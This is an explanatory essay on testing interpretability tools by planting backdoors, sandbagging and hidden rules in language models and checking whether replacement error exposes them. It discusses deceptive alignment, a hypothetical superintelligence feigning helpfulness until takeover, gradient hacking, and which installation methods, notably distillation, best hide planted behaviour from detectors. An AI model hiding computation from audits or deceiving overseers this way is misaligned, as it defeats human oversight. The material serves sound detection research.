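# Planting hidden computation to test whether an interpretation's unexplained error reveals it

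## What the test asks and why it matters to the dispute

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which steps inside a neural network turn a given input into a given output. Developers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the steps that the trained network carries out, and they mostly do not know what those steps are. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and checking those hypotheses.

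One way to check an interpretation is to run it in place of the network, as a replacement, and measure what it fails to reproduce. This difference between the network and its replacement is the unexplained error. A small error may be harmless noise, or it may be the one thing in the network worth finding, and its size alone doesn't show which. Experimenters can partly address this problem by deliberately hiding a computation in a network and checking whether the unexplained error reveals it.

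The interest in that remainder comes mostly from AI safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual safety measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), work on a model's behaviour and so are not robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well for strategic reasons while its aims are different. If observing behaviour cannot reveal this, researchers have to examine the model's internals, and they need to know whether an interpretation that accounts for nearly everything could still leave out the dangerous part.

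### A small model and two ways to rewrite it

A company might use a small language model to screen expense claims. The model reads a claim, such as "Taxi to the airport, £38, receipt attached", and answers "approve" or "reject". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. It cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers it computes while processing a claim are its activations. They differ from its parameters, which training sets and which stay the same for every claim.

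Each token's list of numbers passes up through the model's layers, and every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Many of them also call the unexplained error "the residual", but the two are unrelated. In the expense model, an early layer might add something that stands for "taxi fare" and a middle layer something for "receipt attached", and the last layers would use both to push the answer towards "approve".

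Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once, and so do attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Researchers therefore look for units that each mean one thing, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has been the most popular tool for finding them. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, described it in passing in the episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) as recreating a layer of activations out of many components, only a few of which should switch on for any given input. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

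Suppose that the activation at the last token of the taxi claim is (2.0, 1.0, 0.4), though a real model's activation would have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE has a learned dictionary of eight directions and uses two of them for this claim, one along the first number with strength 2 and one along the second with strength 1. Their sum is (2.0, 1.0, 0.0), which leaves (0.0, 0.0, 0.4) as the unexplained error. The dictionary may have no entry that points that way, or it may have one that the SAE left out because training penalizes every entry in use and 0.4 was too small to justify a third. The SAE supplies only the directions. The names "taxi fare" and "receipt attached" come from a person, or another model, who has looked at the claims on which each entry switches on.

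Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which reads the residual stream at one token and adds a result to it. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to give the same output as such a block when it gets the same input. Suppose one block in the expense model holds the rule "over £500 and no receipt, so push towards reject". An SAE placed after the block describes the push, but the block still computes it. A transcoder replaces the block's computation, so if it did not learn the rule in training, its output will lack the push.

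To run a replacement in the model's place, experimenters stop the model partway through the claim, swap the real activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) for the SAE's version (2.0, 1.0, 0.0), and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from "approve" to "reject", the missing 0.4 affected the decision on this claim; otherwise it did not. The unexplained error can therefore be measured in activations or in outputs, and it can be large by one measure and small by the other. A replacement can also stand in for the whole model, as when a second, simpler model answers all the claims by itself. The definition does not require that a person be able to read the replacement.

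### Planting something and looking for it

To test whether an instrument works, experimenters need a case where they already know the answer. A backdoor provides one. It is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. For example, someone could train the expense model to approve any claim containing the words "blue heron", however absurd, while handling all other claims as before.

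The expense model is now also a model organism, which is a model that AI researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can try out methods on it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies to learn about other animals. A model organism need not have a backdoor; a model trained to flatter its users all the time is one too. Sharkey and colleagues list model organisms among the ways to check hypotheses, and this test uses one for that purpose.

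Experimenters make two versions of one model, with the same architecture. They train the heron rule into one, the host, and leave it out of the other, the clean twin. The people who build a replacement for each version use the same method and ordinary claims, and are not told the trigger. The experimenters then measure the unexplained error on ordinary claims, on claims that contain "blue heron", and on near-misses such as a dinner at the Grey Heron. They check whether the host's error is larger than the twin's, and on which claims.

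The host's error needs to be compared with the twin's because an SAE leaves some error on any model. A heron of any colour is also unusual in an expense claim, so the error may well rise even in a model with nothing planted in it. If the error on heron claims were 0.40 in the host and 0.38 in the twin, it would mostly reflect an unusual word. If it were 0.40 in the host and 0.05 in the twin, the unusual word would explain little of the host's error. The host has also had more training than the twin, which can shift its activations for reasons unrelated to the planted computation. A careful experimenter therefore adds a sham-tuned control, a twin with the same amount of extra training on harmless claims only.

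### The dispute over "% of loss explained"

Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right ones, and training reduces it. As one measure of an explanation's completeness, interpretability researchers often report the percentage of the loss it accounts for. This is roughly how much of the gap in loss between a trivial baseline and the real model closes when the explanation makes the predictions.

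On his LessWrong page for short posts, the alignment researcher Vojta Kovařík objected to judging an explanation by the percentage of the loss it accounts for. He described a misaligned superintelligence X that pretends to be a helpful assistant A, and acts as A except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" then accounts for 100% of the loss, yet using X is still fatal. For the percentage to be a robust guide, the explanation would have to cover the inputs that matter. Since nobody can say in advance which those are, it would have to cover all possible inputs. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard by including arbitrary inputs in their definition.

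Suppose the company tests a replacement for the host expense model on 10,000 claims, one of which mentions a blue heron. A replacement that lacks the heron rule agrees with the host on 9,999 of them, or 99.99%. If no claim in the test set mentions a heron, the two agree on every claim. If the company scores both against the correct answers, the replacement does slightly better than the host, because it rejects the absurd heron claim that the host approves. An explanation can therefore get a better loss-based score by leaving out the misbehaviour.

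Kovařík allowed one exception: the flaw goes away if people actually replace the system with its explanation. If the company switched off the host and let the replacement screen the claims, the heron rule would go too, provided the replacement had not copied it. The drawback is lost performance. According to one claim, an explanation that captures less than 98% of performance, relative to a baseline that predicts from single words or pairs of words, reduces a model from the level of GPT-4 to that of the older GPT-3.5. Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he was less worried by this than others were. He wrote that performance over all text does not matter on narrow tasks, and that a new generation's safety-relevant abilities may jump so much that even a damaged copy is competitive with the previous generation. But if two per cent of performance can account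 for the difference between two generations of language model, it can easily include a heron rule.

One reply to Kovařík said that he had mistaken the purpose of the percentage, since nobody expects to learn from it alone that a superintelligence is about to kill everyone. According to the reply, interpretability researchers hope to use explanations to understand a model's internals, so that the circuit they find in a model X would include a part that computes whether X can take over the world. The reply also described a second approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag when a model does something the existing explanation does not cover, without trying to understand the internals.

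The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed that programme, explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts what a set of security cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Likewise, the expense model may approve a claim because of the receipt or because of the heron. Filan expressed the hope behind this work when he introduced his interview with ARC's Mark Xu in AXRP (2023), asking whether there is a way to detect bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like.

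The company can keep using the host, which is the better model, and use the replacement as an alarm. It runs both on every claim and releases the host's answer only if the two answers differ by less than some threshold. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, sketches two versions of this method. In one, researchers remove parts of the network until it is much simpler but still performs reasonably on average, then flag inputs where the full network does well but the simplified one does not predict that success. In the other, they train a simpler and possibly unrelated network to similar average performance and "hope that it doesn't replicate behavior on anomalous inputs". Researchers can plant a backdoor to test whether that hope is justified.

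### What 99.9% would buy

In another reply, a commenter defended the percentage more directly. The commenter argued that anyone who explains a high fraction of the loss in terms people can follow must have achieved something impressive, at least on tasks for which people do not already know an algorithm. When they do know one, they can get a high score by writing it down and matching the model's answers, without learning how the model gets them. For those tasks, the commenter wanted something like causal scrubbing, a procedure that swaps activations between inputs the explanation treats as equivalent and checks that the model still performs as it should. Kovařík agreed and suggested a milder wording, that the percentage is a good way to track intellectual progress but 100% does not mean that anyone understands what is going on inside the system.

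The reply accepted the new wording and made the strongest claim in the thread. It argued that if developers train an AI in the ordinary way on examples drawn independently from one source, and researchers then explain 99.9% of its loss and confirm that the explanation fully corresponds to the internals, the researchers would probably understand almost everything interesting the model had learned. They would also find the deception described in typical stories of deceptive alignment, because such an AI probably reasons about whether to deceive on a fairly large fraction of inputs. Its scheming would be part of how it produces ordinary answers, so no one could explain those answers in such detail without finding it.

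The conditions in that claim matter a lot, because high percentages are easy to get without them. *Dmitry's Koan* points out that tracking which words tend to follow the last two or three is enough to explain almost all the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama model, if the baseline is an untrained network with random weights. A desktop computer can do this without any learning, and no one would say that these word statistics explain Llama. A comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* similarly calls the numbers misleadingly big when the baseline comes from setting the activations to zero. So 99.9% is meaningful when the baseline is demanding, a person can read the explanation, and someone has checked it against the model's internals. An SAE's score only partly meets the last two conditions.

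The same reply also conceded that the researchers might still die, either because the key part was in the 0.1% they had not understood or because something got into the model by a route other than ordinary training. Its examples of such routes were gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, and somebody putting in a backdoor.

This concession is awkward for the planted test because backdoors are the easiest thing for experimenters to plant. The scheming model described in the reply schemes on a large fraction of inputs, so the computation involved leaves traces in ordinary activations. The heron rule is almost never triggered. Some part of the model must check every claim for the phrase, but on an ordinary claim the check can output zero and add nothing to the residual stream, so a replacement that omits the check produces no extra error. The discussion on *d0themath's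 Shortform* raises a similar doubt about *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known set of experiments with deliberately backdoored language models. It suggests thinking of those models as carrying a trojan (another word for a backdoor), and presumes that the mechanism behind them is very different from that of a model that has come to deceive because deception serves its goals. A backdoor is therefore probably less realistic than the deception described in the reply, and harder to detect from the unexplained error.

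### Two rival predictions

Nobody in the thread proposed an experiment, but the expense model turns the two positions into one.

If Kovařík is right, researchers who build their replacements from ordinary claims will score as well on the host as on the clean twin, and the unexplained error on ordinary claims will look the same in both. They will not be able to tell from these results which model carries the heron rule. Raising the score from 99% to 99.9% will not help, because the rule contributes nothing to what they are scoring.

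The replies suggest the opposite result, that the host's unexplained error will exceed the twin's, but they differ on when. The anomaly detection reply requires only that the error rise when the trigger appears. On "blue heron" claims, it should be higher in the host than in the twin, and higher than on near-misses, even though the people who built the replacement had never seen the phrase. The argument about 99.9% also implies that the planted computation should be detectable on ordinary claims, either because the researchers cannot reach so high a score without explaining it, or because it leaves more unexplained error in the host than in the twin. Given the concession about backdoors, this applies only to planted computation that is active on ordinary inputs, which is a reason to plant some of that kind as well.

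The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks in the thread. Kovařík's argument is about scores on the inputs people already have, and he could accept that the error jumps when X finally acts. An experiment has to report the errors on ordinary and triggered claims separately, because an average of the two cannot distinguish the positions. A rise on triggered claims would support using a replacement as an alarm, but it would not support the idea that a good score before deployment shows that a model can be trusted.

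The alarm may also fail. In the later layers, the activations on a heron claim may look just like those on any claim that the model is about to approve. An SAE trained on thousands of approvals at that point would reconstruct this one from its usual entries, leaving hardly any error and keeping the fraudulent approval intact. Detectors that rely on other signs of anomaly have also had uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, researchers at EleutherAI trained a large variety of detectors to flag inputs that differ from the training environment, and got high discrimination on some tasks but not on all. Whether the unexplained error does any better will depend a good deal on where the planted rule sits in the model and how much of the model's ordinary machinery it reuses.

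## Choosing what to plant and how to install it

Experimenters influence both of these through what they plant and how they install it, but they can fully determine them only by writing the network's weights themselves. Otherwise they know what the host model does and have to guess how.

### The kind of computation

The heron rule is a backdoor, and backdoors are popular because the experimenter decides exactly when they activate. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fine-tune (further train) a small language model to answer trivia questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, they put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user instead. A user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito then gets "Lima" without the phrase and "Quito" with it. The phrase is the trigger,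 and the misbehaviour it activates is called the payload.

With a locked capability, by contrast, the host does a task badly until it sees a password. The expense model might spot forged receipts, for example, but only in claims that contain the password. The experimenters hide a whole skill, so there is more for the unexplained error to reveal once the password appears. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that prompting and further training easily bring out such abilities. This is a serious fault in a test of elicitation methods, but it matters less in a test of unexplained error, provided that nobody who builds the replacement finds the password by accident.

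Finke and colleagues plant deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Their host scans code for security flaws but doesn't report the ones its overseer would probably miss. A weaker model, standing in for the overseer, found about 91% of the easy flaws and 8% of the hard ones on test samples, against 98% and 71% for the host before the extra training. The host has to find each flaw and judge how hard it is before it can hide it, rather than respond to a password or phrase. Most of the computation is therefore ordinary code analysis, with a small change near the end. A replacement could reproduce nearly all of that computation and still get the host's verdict wrong.

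For comparison, Finke and colleagues also built a version with an explicit gate, a small separate network that reads the host's activations and sets the answer to "secure" in hard cases. It was the only earlier design they rated as robust to further training. It also suits the planted test because the experimenters know exactly where the gate is.

Experimenters can also plant a secret decision rule that runs all the time. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to give yes-or-no answers by hidden rules. A typical model reads ten fields about a car, such as price, brand and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. Each rule is a randomly drawn decision tree of depth one to four. A tree of depth three tests three of the ten fields in turn and ends in yes or no on each of its eight branches. The researchers trained each model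 on 100,000 examples and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of a validation set. They put the rules in the weights because a tool could find a rule in the prompt just by reading the prompt.

Since the rule decides every answer, a replacement that lacks it will fail on ordinary inputs. Planting a decision rule is therefore a fair test of the claim that explaining 99.9% of the loss would expose whatever matters, but a poor test of Kovařík's objection. Zhong and colleagues still found their rules hard to recover. When the model gave no reasons for its decisions, or gave misleading ones, methods that measure how sensitive the answer is to each field raised an investigator's accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing, which uses transcoders, did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as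 trees, so they know which fields matter and at what thresholds, but not which steps the network takes.

### Size, rarity and near-misses

The smallest plant is a single direction that the model adds to the residual stream when some condition holds. An SAE can capture that with one dictionary entry. The heron rule needs more, because the model has to detect two conditions and combine them. Let p be 1 when the previous token is "blue" and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 when the current token is "heron" and 0 otherwise. The detector is p × q. A replacement with an entry for this product reproduces the detector exactly, but one that can only compute a weighted sum of p and q cannot.

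Where the error from this failure appears depends on how rare the words are. If p and q are independent and each is 1 half the time, the best sum is p/2 + q/2 − 1/4. It accounts for two thirds of the variance in p × q and is off by 1/4 in every case, so the error is as large on near-misses as on the trigger. If each word instead appears one time in a thousand, the best sum is close to zero everywhere. It accounts for about 0.2% of the variance, and almost all the error falls on the trigger. Comparing triggers with near-misses would therefore show no difference in the size of the error when the words are common, even though the replacement lacks the same step whether they are common or rare.

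*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports a similar failure in small transformers with known programs, two of which detect a sequence of two symbols. Researchers rebuilt the result as a sum of features of the separate inputs and wrote it back into the residual stream, which recovered only about 55% of the variance in the readout.

Two gates can also behave identically but work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two transformers that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks the previous letter and the current letter separately, then combines the results. The two networks give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. But on "aa", one of the two separate checks is already on. If the heron rule has a two-part gate like this, a dinner at the Grey Heron will activate part of it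 while the answer stays normal, so a rise in unexplained error on near-misses would be a real sign of the plant. With a joint gate, the same rise would be a false alarm.

When deciding how rare a trigger should be, experimenters have to distinguish how often it appears in the host's training from how often it appears in use. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) uses 200 triggered and 200 clean examples for each task, so the trigger is in half the training data, though a user might never type it. Other studies use a topic as the trigger, such as food, which comes up often in ordinary text. Planting versions at several rates makes sense because Kovařík's prediction is more likely to hold for a rare phrase, while the replies are more likely to be right about a rule that applies constantly. These designs don't cover the triggers that *ToxScreen* (2026) describes as the most dangerous, which depend on a model's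 awareness of its situation and can't be written down in a few tokens.

The model may also learn a slightly different trigger from the one experimenters plant. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports that close variants of a trigger activated the backdoor fully or partly, while paraphrases never did.

### Fine-tuning, ordinary training and distillation

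Most experimenters install a plant by fine-tuning a finished model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce chosen text, which can be conversations that show the unwanted habit or invented documents that describe it as fact. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they give it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and the original model serves as the clean twin. However, intense training on one narrow habit may leave marks that no naturally acquired habit would have.

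Experimenters can avoid some of this by altering part of the data in an ordinary training stage and running the whole stage again. This takes much more computing power and requires the original data, which few developers publish. The clean twin is the model from the unaltered run. In distillation, they train a clean model, the student, on the answers of a teacher model that already has the habit. The student is never trained on the odd documents or staged conversations used to train the teacher.

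### Networks built from known programs

To know the steps themselves, researchers have to write them. Lindner and colleagues built a compiler for this, Tracr, in 2023. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) explains that Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute, and turns it into transformer weights. The network isn't trained, so its readability comes from the compiler, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes. The compiler also has to give separate variables directions at right angles to each other, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). This is about the easiest case for an SAE, so success there would be weak evidence that it works on ordinary models.

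InterpBench, a 2024 collection of 86 such programs, tried to narrow this gap by translating compiled transformers into ones whose weights statistically resemble those from ordinary training. The trade-off remains, though, because researchers can't be sure that a realistically trained model learned the algorithm they intended, and forcing the algorithm on it may make the result less realistic.

In more recent work, AI systems write the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, frontier language models read a game's description and source code, then set the weights of a small network to play it. One of these networks uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and its units act as on-off switches. Work on larger hosts has also begun. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent writes new capabilities into a language model's weights, and a related method, Tracr-Injection,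 distils known algorithms into pretrained language models. If this approach proves reliable, it would suit the planted test very well, because the host would be an ordinary language model and the experimenters would still know what they had put in it.

### The same habit, installed many ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the choice of method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The quirks were a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts.

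They compared seven methods. Six fine-tuned an already trained model with conversations, documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, integrated DPO, they worked the quirk into the data for OLMo's own DPO stage and reran that stage. Repeats with different data and orderings brought the total to 61 models. They then distilled 96 students. For each quirk and architecture, the teachers were the seven trained models and one model that only had the quirk described in its prompt. Each teacher taught a clean model of the other architecture, once with unrelated data mixed in and once without. The researchers crossed architectures because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits through hidden signals in the text.

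With any method, a strong habit is easier to find than a weak one. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, which was about 30% of the time for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Nearly all the trained versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. The researchers also excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could often spot the quirk just by reading the OLMo versions' outputs.

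They looked for the quirks with four methods:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- In activation steering, experimenters add the average difference between the host's activations and the original model's back into the host, and see what it writes.
- The logit lens translates activations partway through a model into the tokens they already point towards.
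- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens with a correction that makes it work better in early layers.

The results varied greatly. For the OLMo submarine models, the table gives the logit-lens signal at the latest layer examined. This signal is the total probability on submarine-related tokens when the lens is applied to the difference between host and original.

| How the experimenters installed the quirk | Quirk shown on military prompts | Logit-lens signal |
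|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, unrelated data mixed in | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, unrelated data mixed in | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The signal differs twentyfold among models that behave almost alike, and it is weakest in the model that mentions submarines most often. When applying the lens to the host alone, without comparing it to the original, the signal for these models stayed below 0.001.

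No ranking of the methods held across quirks, tools and architectures. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO ranked lowest or second lowest for oracles and steering, although the logit lens gave a counterexample on the Italian food quirk. Mixing in unrelated data, which people often recommend to make a plant more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and changed little in four. New synthetic training data made the submarine quirk harder to find at the same strength. The order of the training data barely mattered, though the tests of this covered only the cake quirk.

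Distillation hid the quirks best. At matched strength, activation oracles identified them 41.1% of the time in the trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. The rate for students of DPO teachers was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models are easy to interpret partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural, and that students do not inherit this style.

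Differences in how often the quirk appears cannot explain most of the spread, so something about how the quirk was installed must. It is still unclear what, because models with equal rates on one set of prompts can differ in other ways, and nobody trained the same quirk at several strengths to see how much strength alone contributes. The evidence is also limited to one-billion-parameter models with silly habits.

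Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results. Of twelve Gemma models, only one scored above the noise level on unrelated prompts (0.062 against 0.057). However, they scored the labels of the active dictionary entries and did not examine the unexplained error, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. The study is still relevant to designing a test of that error. A result from one host with one fine-tuned backdoor could easily reverse under another installation method, so an experimenter should plant the same rule in several ways, including in distilled students.

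### Why the complexity of the rule matters

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured how installation affects the rest of the model. They compared 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando*, 20 at each tree depth from one to four, with the base model. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the 80 models kept 85.7% of the base model's score. This share fell with depth, from 89.6% at depth one to 79.6% at depth four.

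They then checked whether an organism's general ability predicts how well investigators recover its rule. For every tool that relied on a language model, accuracy was higher on more capable organisms, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.42. But the same pattern held for an investigator that had no tool and saw only ten inputs with their answers. The organism's general ability could not have affected that investigator's success, because the answers follow the rule whether the organism chats well or badly.

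Wang and colleagues traced the link to the complexity of the rules. Tree depth is a poor measure of complexity because the answers at the leaves are random, so both sides of a split can give the same answer. One of their depth-three rules simplifies to "yes if the car is used", and every investigator recovered it perfectly. Another depends on brand, seats and price, and recovery averaged 0.63. For a better measure, they computed how accurately the best single-field rule could imitate each tree. The average fell from 100% at depth one to 83%, 80% and 71% at the greater depths, and a single field was enough to match half of the depth-two trees.

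By this measure, simpler rules are easier to recover. Models with simpler rules also score higher on general ability, presumably because installing a simple rule damages the model less. When Wang and colleagues controlled for simplicity, no correlation between general ability and recovery remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

The same confusion can arise with unexplained error. If the host with a depth-four rule shows more error than the host with a depth-one rule, the replacement may be missing more of the rule, or the heavier training may have disturbed activations throughout the model. A sham-tuned control should therefore get as much training as its host, and a study of rule size needs one control for each size.

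Some of the damage is avoidable. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 organisms with DPO to the same 95% accuracy on the rule, and chat quality recovered to over 92% of the base model's at every depth. The organisms whose general ability improved most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. The rule's complexity cannot be the cause, because each organism is compared with its own retrained version. So a more realistic plant is not always harder to find, at least with the logit lens.

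Their other suggestion is to move the host partway back towards the base model by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) × W(base) + q × W(host), with q between 0 and 1.

In a medical model with a planted age bias, lowering q from 1 towards 0 raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's. The bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Experimenters can therefore measure the unexplained error at several values of q and see whether it falls with the planted behaviour or with the damage to the model's accuracy.

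### Checking that the plant works

Before building a replacement, the experimenters need to confirm that the host does what they think it does. For triggered inputs, they can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives close to 100% as the expected rate for a working backdoor. Hosts with lower rates are usable, as the quirks show, but the experimenters should then report the error separately for the triggered prompts on which the host misbehaved.

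It is harder to show that the planted behavior stays absent without its trigger, because the result depends on which prompts are tested. Szablewski and colleagues found the quirk in only 0.14% of their trained models' answers to unrelated prompts, on average. But they had screened out prompts about the trigger topic, so the figure doesn't measure how the models behave on prompts that come close to the trigger. Wang and colleagues used a stricter check for their medical models. They wrote pairs of cases that differ only in the trigger feature, such as the patient's age, and tested both for the biased answer. They also included the untriggered cases in the training data, which helped the models learn when to give the biased answer as well as the answer itself.

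The near-misses that experimenters think of will not include every unintended input that activates the planted computation. On LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred models with backdoors, many of which made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Most of the models showed no leakage when the trigger was absent. But when they tried some 12,000 random tokens as triggers, many also worked, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle in effectiveness. An experimenter who treated the tokens that worked as harmless controls would underestimate how well the unexplained error separates triggered inputs from the rest.

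Experimenters also have to confirm that the host still has a locked or withheld capability. Finke and colleagues call this retention and check it by looking for the right answer in the reasoning that the host writes before it replies. If the host has lost the ability to find the flaw, there is nothing left to detect, and a finding of no extra error would be correct but uninteresting.

The last check is whether the model's ordinary abilities have changed, and one overall score is not enough to show this. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with versions fine-tuned on clean data, which serve the same purpose as a sham-tuned control. The differences were around zero on three standard benchmarks, but ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, even though none of the backdoors involved misconceptions.

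Sometimes the side effect comes from a mistake in training. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a collection of models with hidden behaviours, reports that some of the models were making up the user's side of the conversation because of a bug in the training data. After the bug was fixed, the three retrained models that were tested kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's instruction-following performance. In a planted test on the faulty models, the invented user turns could well have raised the unexplained error, and the increase would have been wrongly attributed to the hidden behaviour.

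## Choosing the replacement and the data it is trained on

Once the host works as intended, the experimenters have to decide which model to train the replacement on and which inputs to use. The same host can show a large error on heron claims under one choice and almost none under another. The error measures what has changed since planting if the replacement was trained on the model from before it, or what an examination of the host has missed if the replacement was trained on the host itself.

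Experimenters can train the replacement in three main ways. In the clean arm, they train it on the clean model before planting anything, then apply it to the host. In the audit arm, they train it on the host with ordinary inputs only. This is closest to a real audit, where the auditor has the suspect model but doesn't know the trigger. In the informed arm, they train it on the host and include trigger inputs.

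In each arm, the key question is whether the planted computation ends up in the SAE's error or in its dictionary. The SAE for the expense model represented the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) as "taxi fare" with strength 2 and "receipt attached" with strength 1, which left an error of 0.4. If the heron rule adds 3 to the third number, the activation becomes (2.0, 1.0, 3.4). If no dictionary entry points in the direction of the third number, the plant enters the error, which rises to 3.4. If the dictionary has learned an entry for that direction, it absorbs the plant, so the SAE reproduces the 3.4 and the error stays small.

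The rule might instead add 3 to the second number, giving (2.0, 4.0, 0.4). The SAE's "receipt attached" feature is then unusually strong, but the error is still 0.4 because the SAE has reconstructed the planted change from an existing feature. The later layers respond as they would to strong evidence of a receipt, and the model approves the claim.

### The clean arm

The experimenters train a dictionary on the clean model with ordinary claims and freeze it. They then plant the heron rule and run the frozen dictionary on the host. The dictionary can't learn the rule, because its training ended before the rule was planted. It can still reconstruct the rule, and how easily it does so depends on the type of replacement.

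An SAE only has to describe the activation after the rule has acted, whereas a transcoder has to predict a block's output from its input. Write x for that input in the host. The error of a transcoder trained on the clean model is then

host block(x) − transcoder(x) = [host block(x) − clean block(x)] + [clean block(x) − transcoder(x)].

The first bracket is what the further training changed in the block, and the second is the transcoder's ordinary error. If the heron rule is in this block, its push appears in the first bracket even when it points along "receipt attached", where an SAE would have reconstructed it. But if the push comes from an earlier block, the transcoder receives it as part of x and processes it like any other receipt. A clean-model transcoder therefore detects a changed block well, provided it replaces that block.

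This arm takes little compute because ready-made dictionaries exist. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes a public collection with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Experimenters could plant a rule in one of these models and apply the published dictionaries straight away. However, *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone can tamper with a dictionary so that it changes a model's behaviour when inserted, while several of the dictionary's usual quality scores change little.

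The clean arm also requires a clean model that the experimenters trust. A company that fine-tuned its own expense model has one, but an outside auditor may not. If the rule was added during the original training, a clean model may not exist.

### How well dictionaries survive fine-tuning

The first bracket in the equation covers every change, harmless or not, so the size of the change from ordinary fine-tuning matters a lot. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) measured it in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, using SAEs trained on the base models with general text. Switching the base model's input to chat text raised the unexplained share of variance by about five percentage points. Switching to the chat model on the same text added another two to three. The SAEs degraded very little on the Qwen models, which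 the paper attributes to the large amount of conversation in those models' original training data.

Changing the text caused more of the drop than changing the model did. An experimenter who borrows a dictionary trained on web pages and tests it on expense claims may therefore see most of the extra error before planting anything. Training the dictionary on ordinary expense claims avoids this.

The drop can also be much larger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from an AI safety course, applied base-model SAEs to one model tuned for mathematics and another for Python. The table shows its results. Added loss is the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

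| Model and fine-tuning | Variance explained, base → tuned | Added loss, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Gemma-2b, chat and then Python | 0.97 → −10.27 | 0.51 → 4.21 |

A negative value means that the SAE did worse than guessing the average activation every time. Nobody had planted anything in the Python model, yet any test that looked for a rise in error would have flagged it. The Mistral result shows a milder version of the same problem, and only in the activations. Explained variance fell by ten points, while the added loss barely changed.

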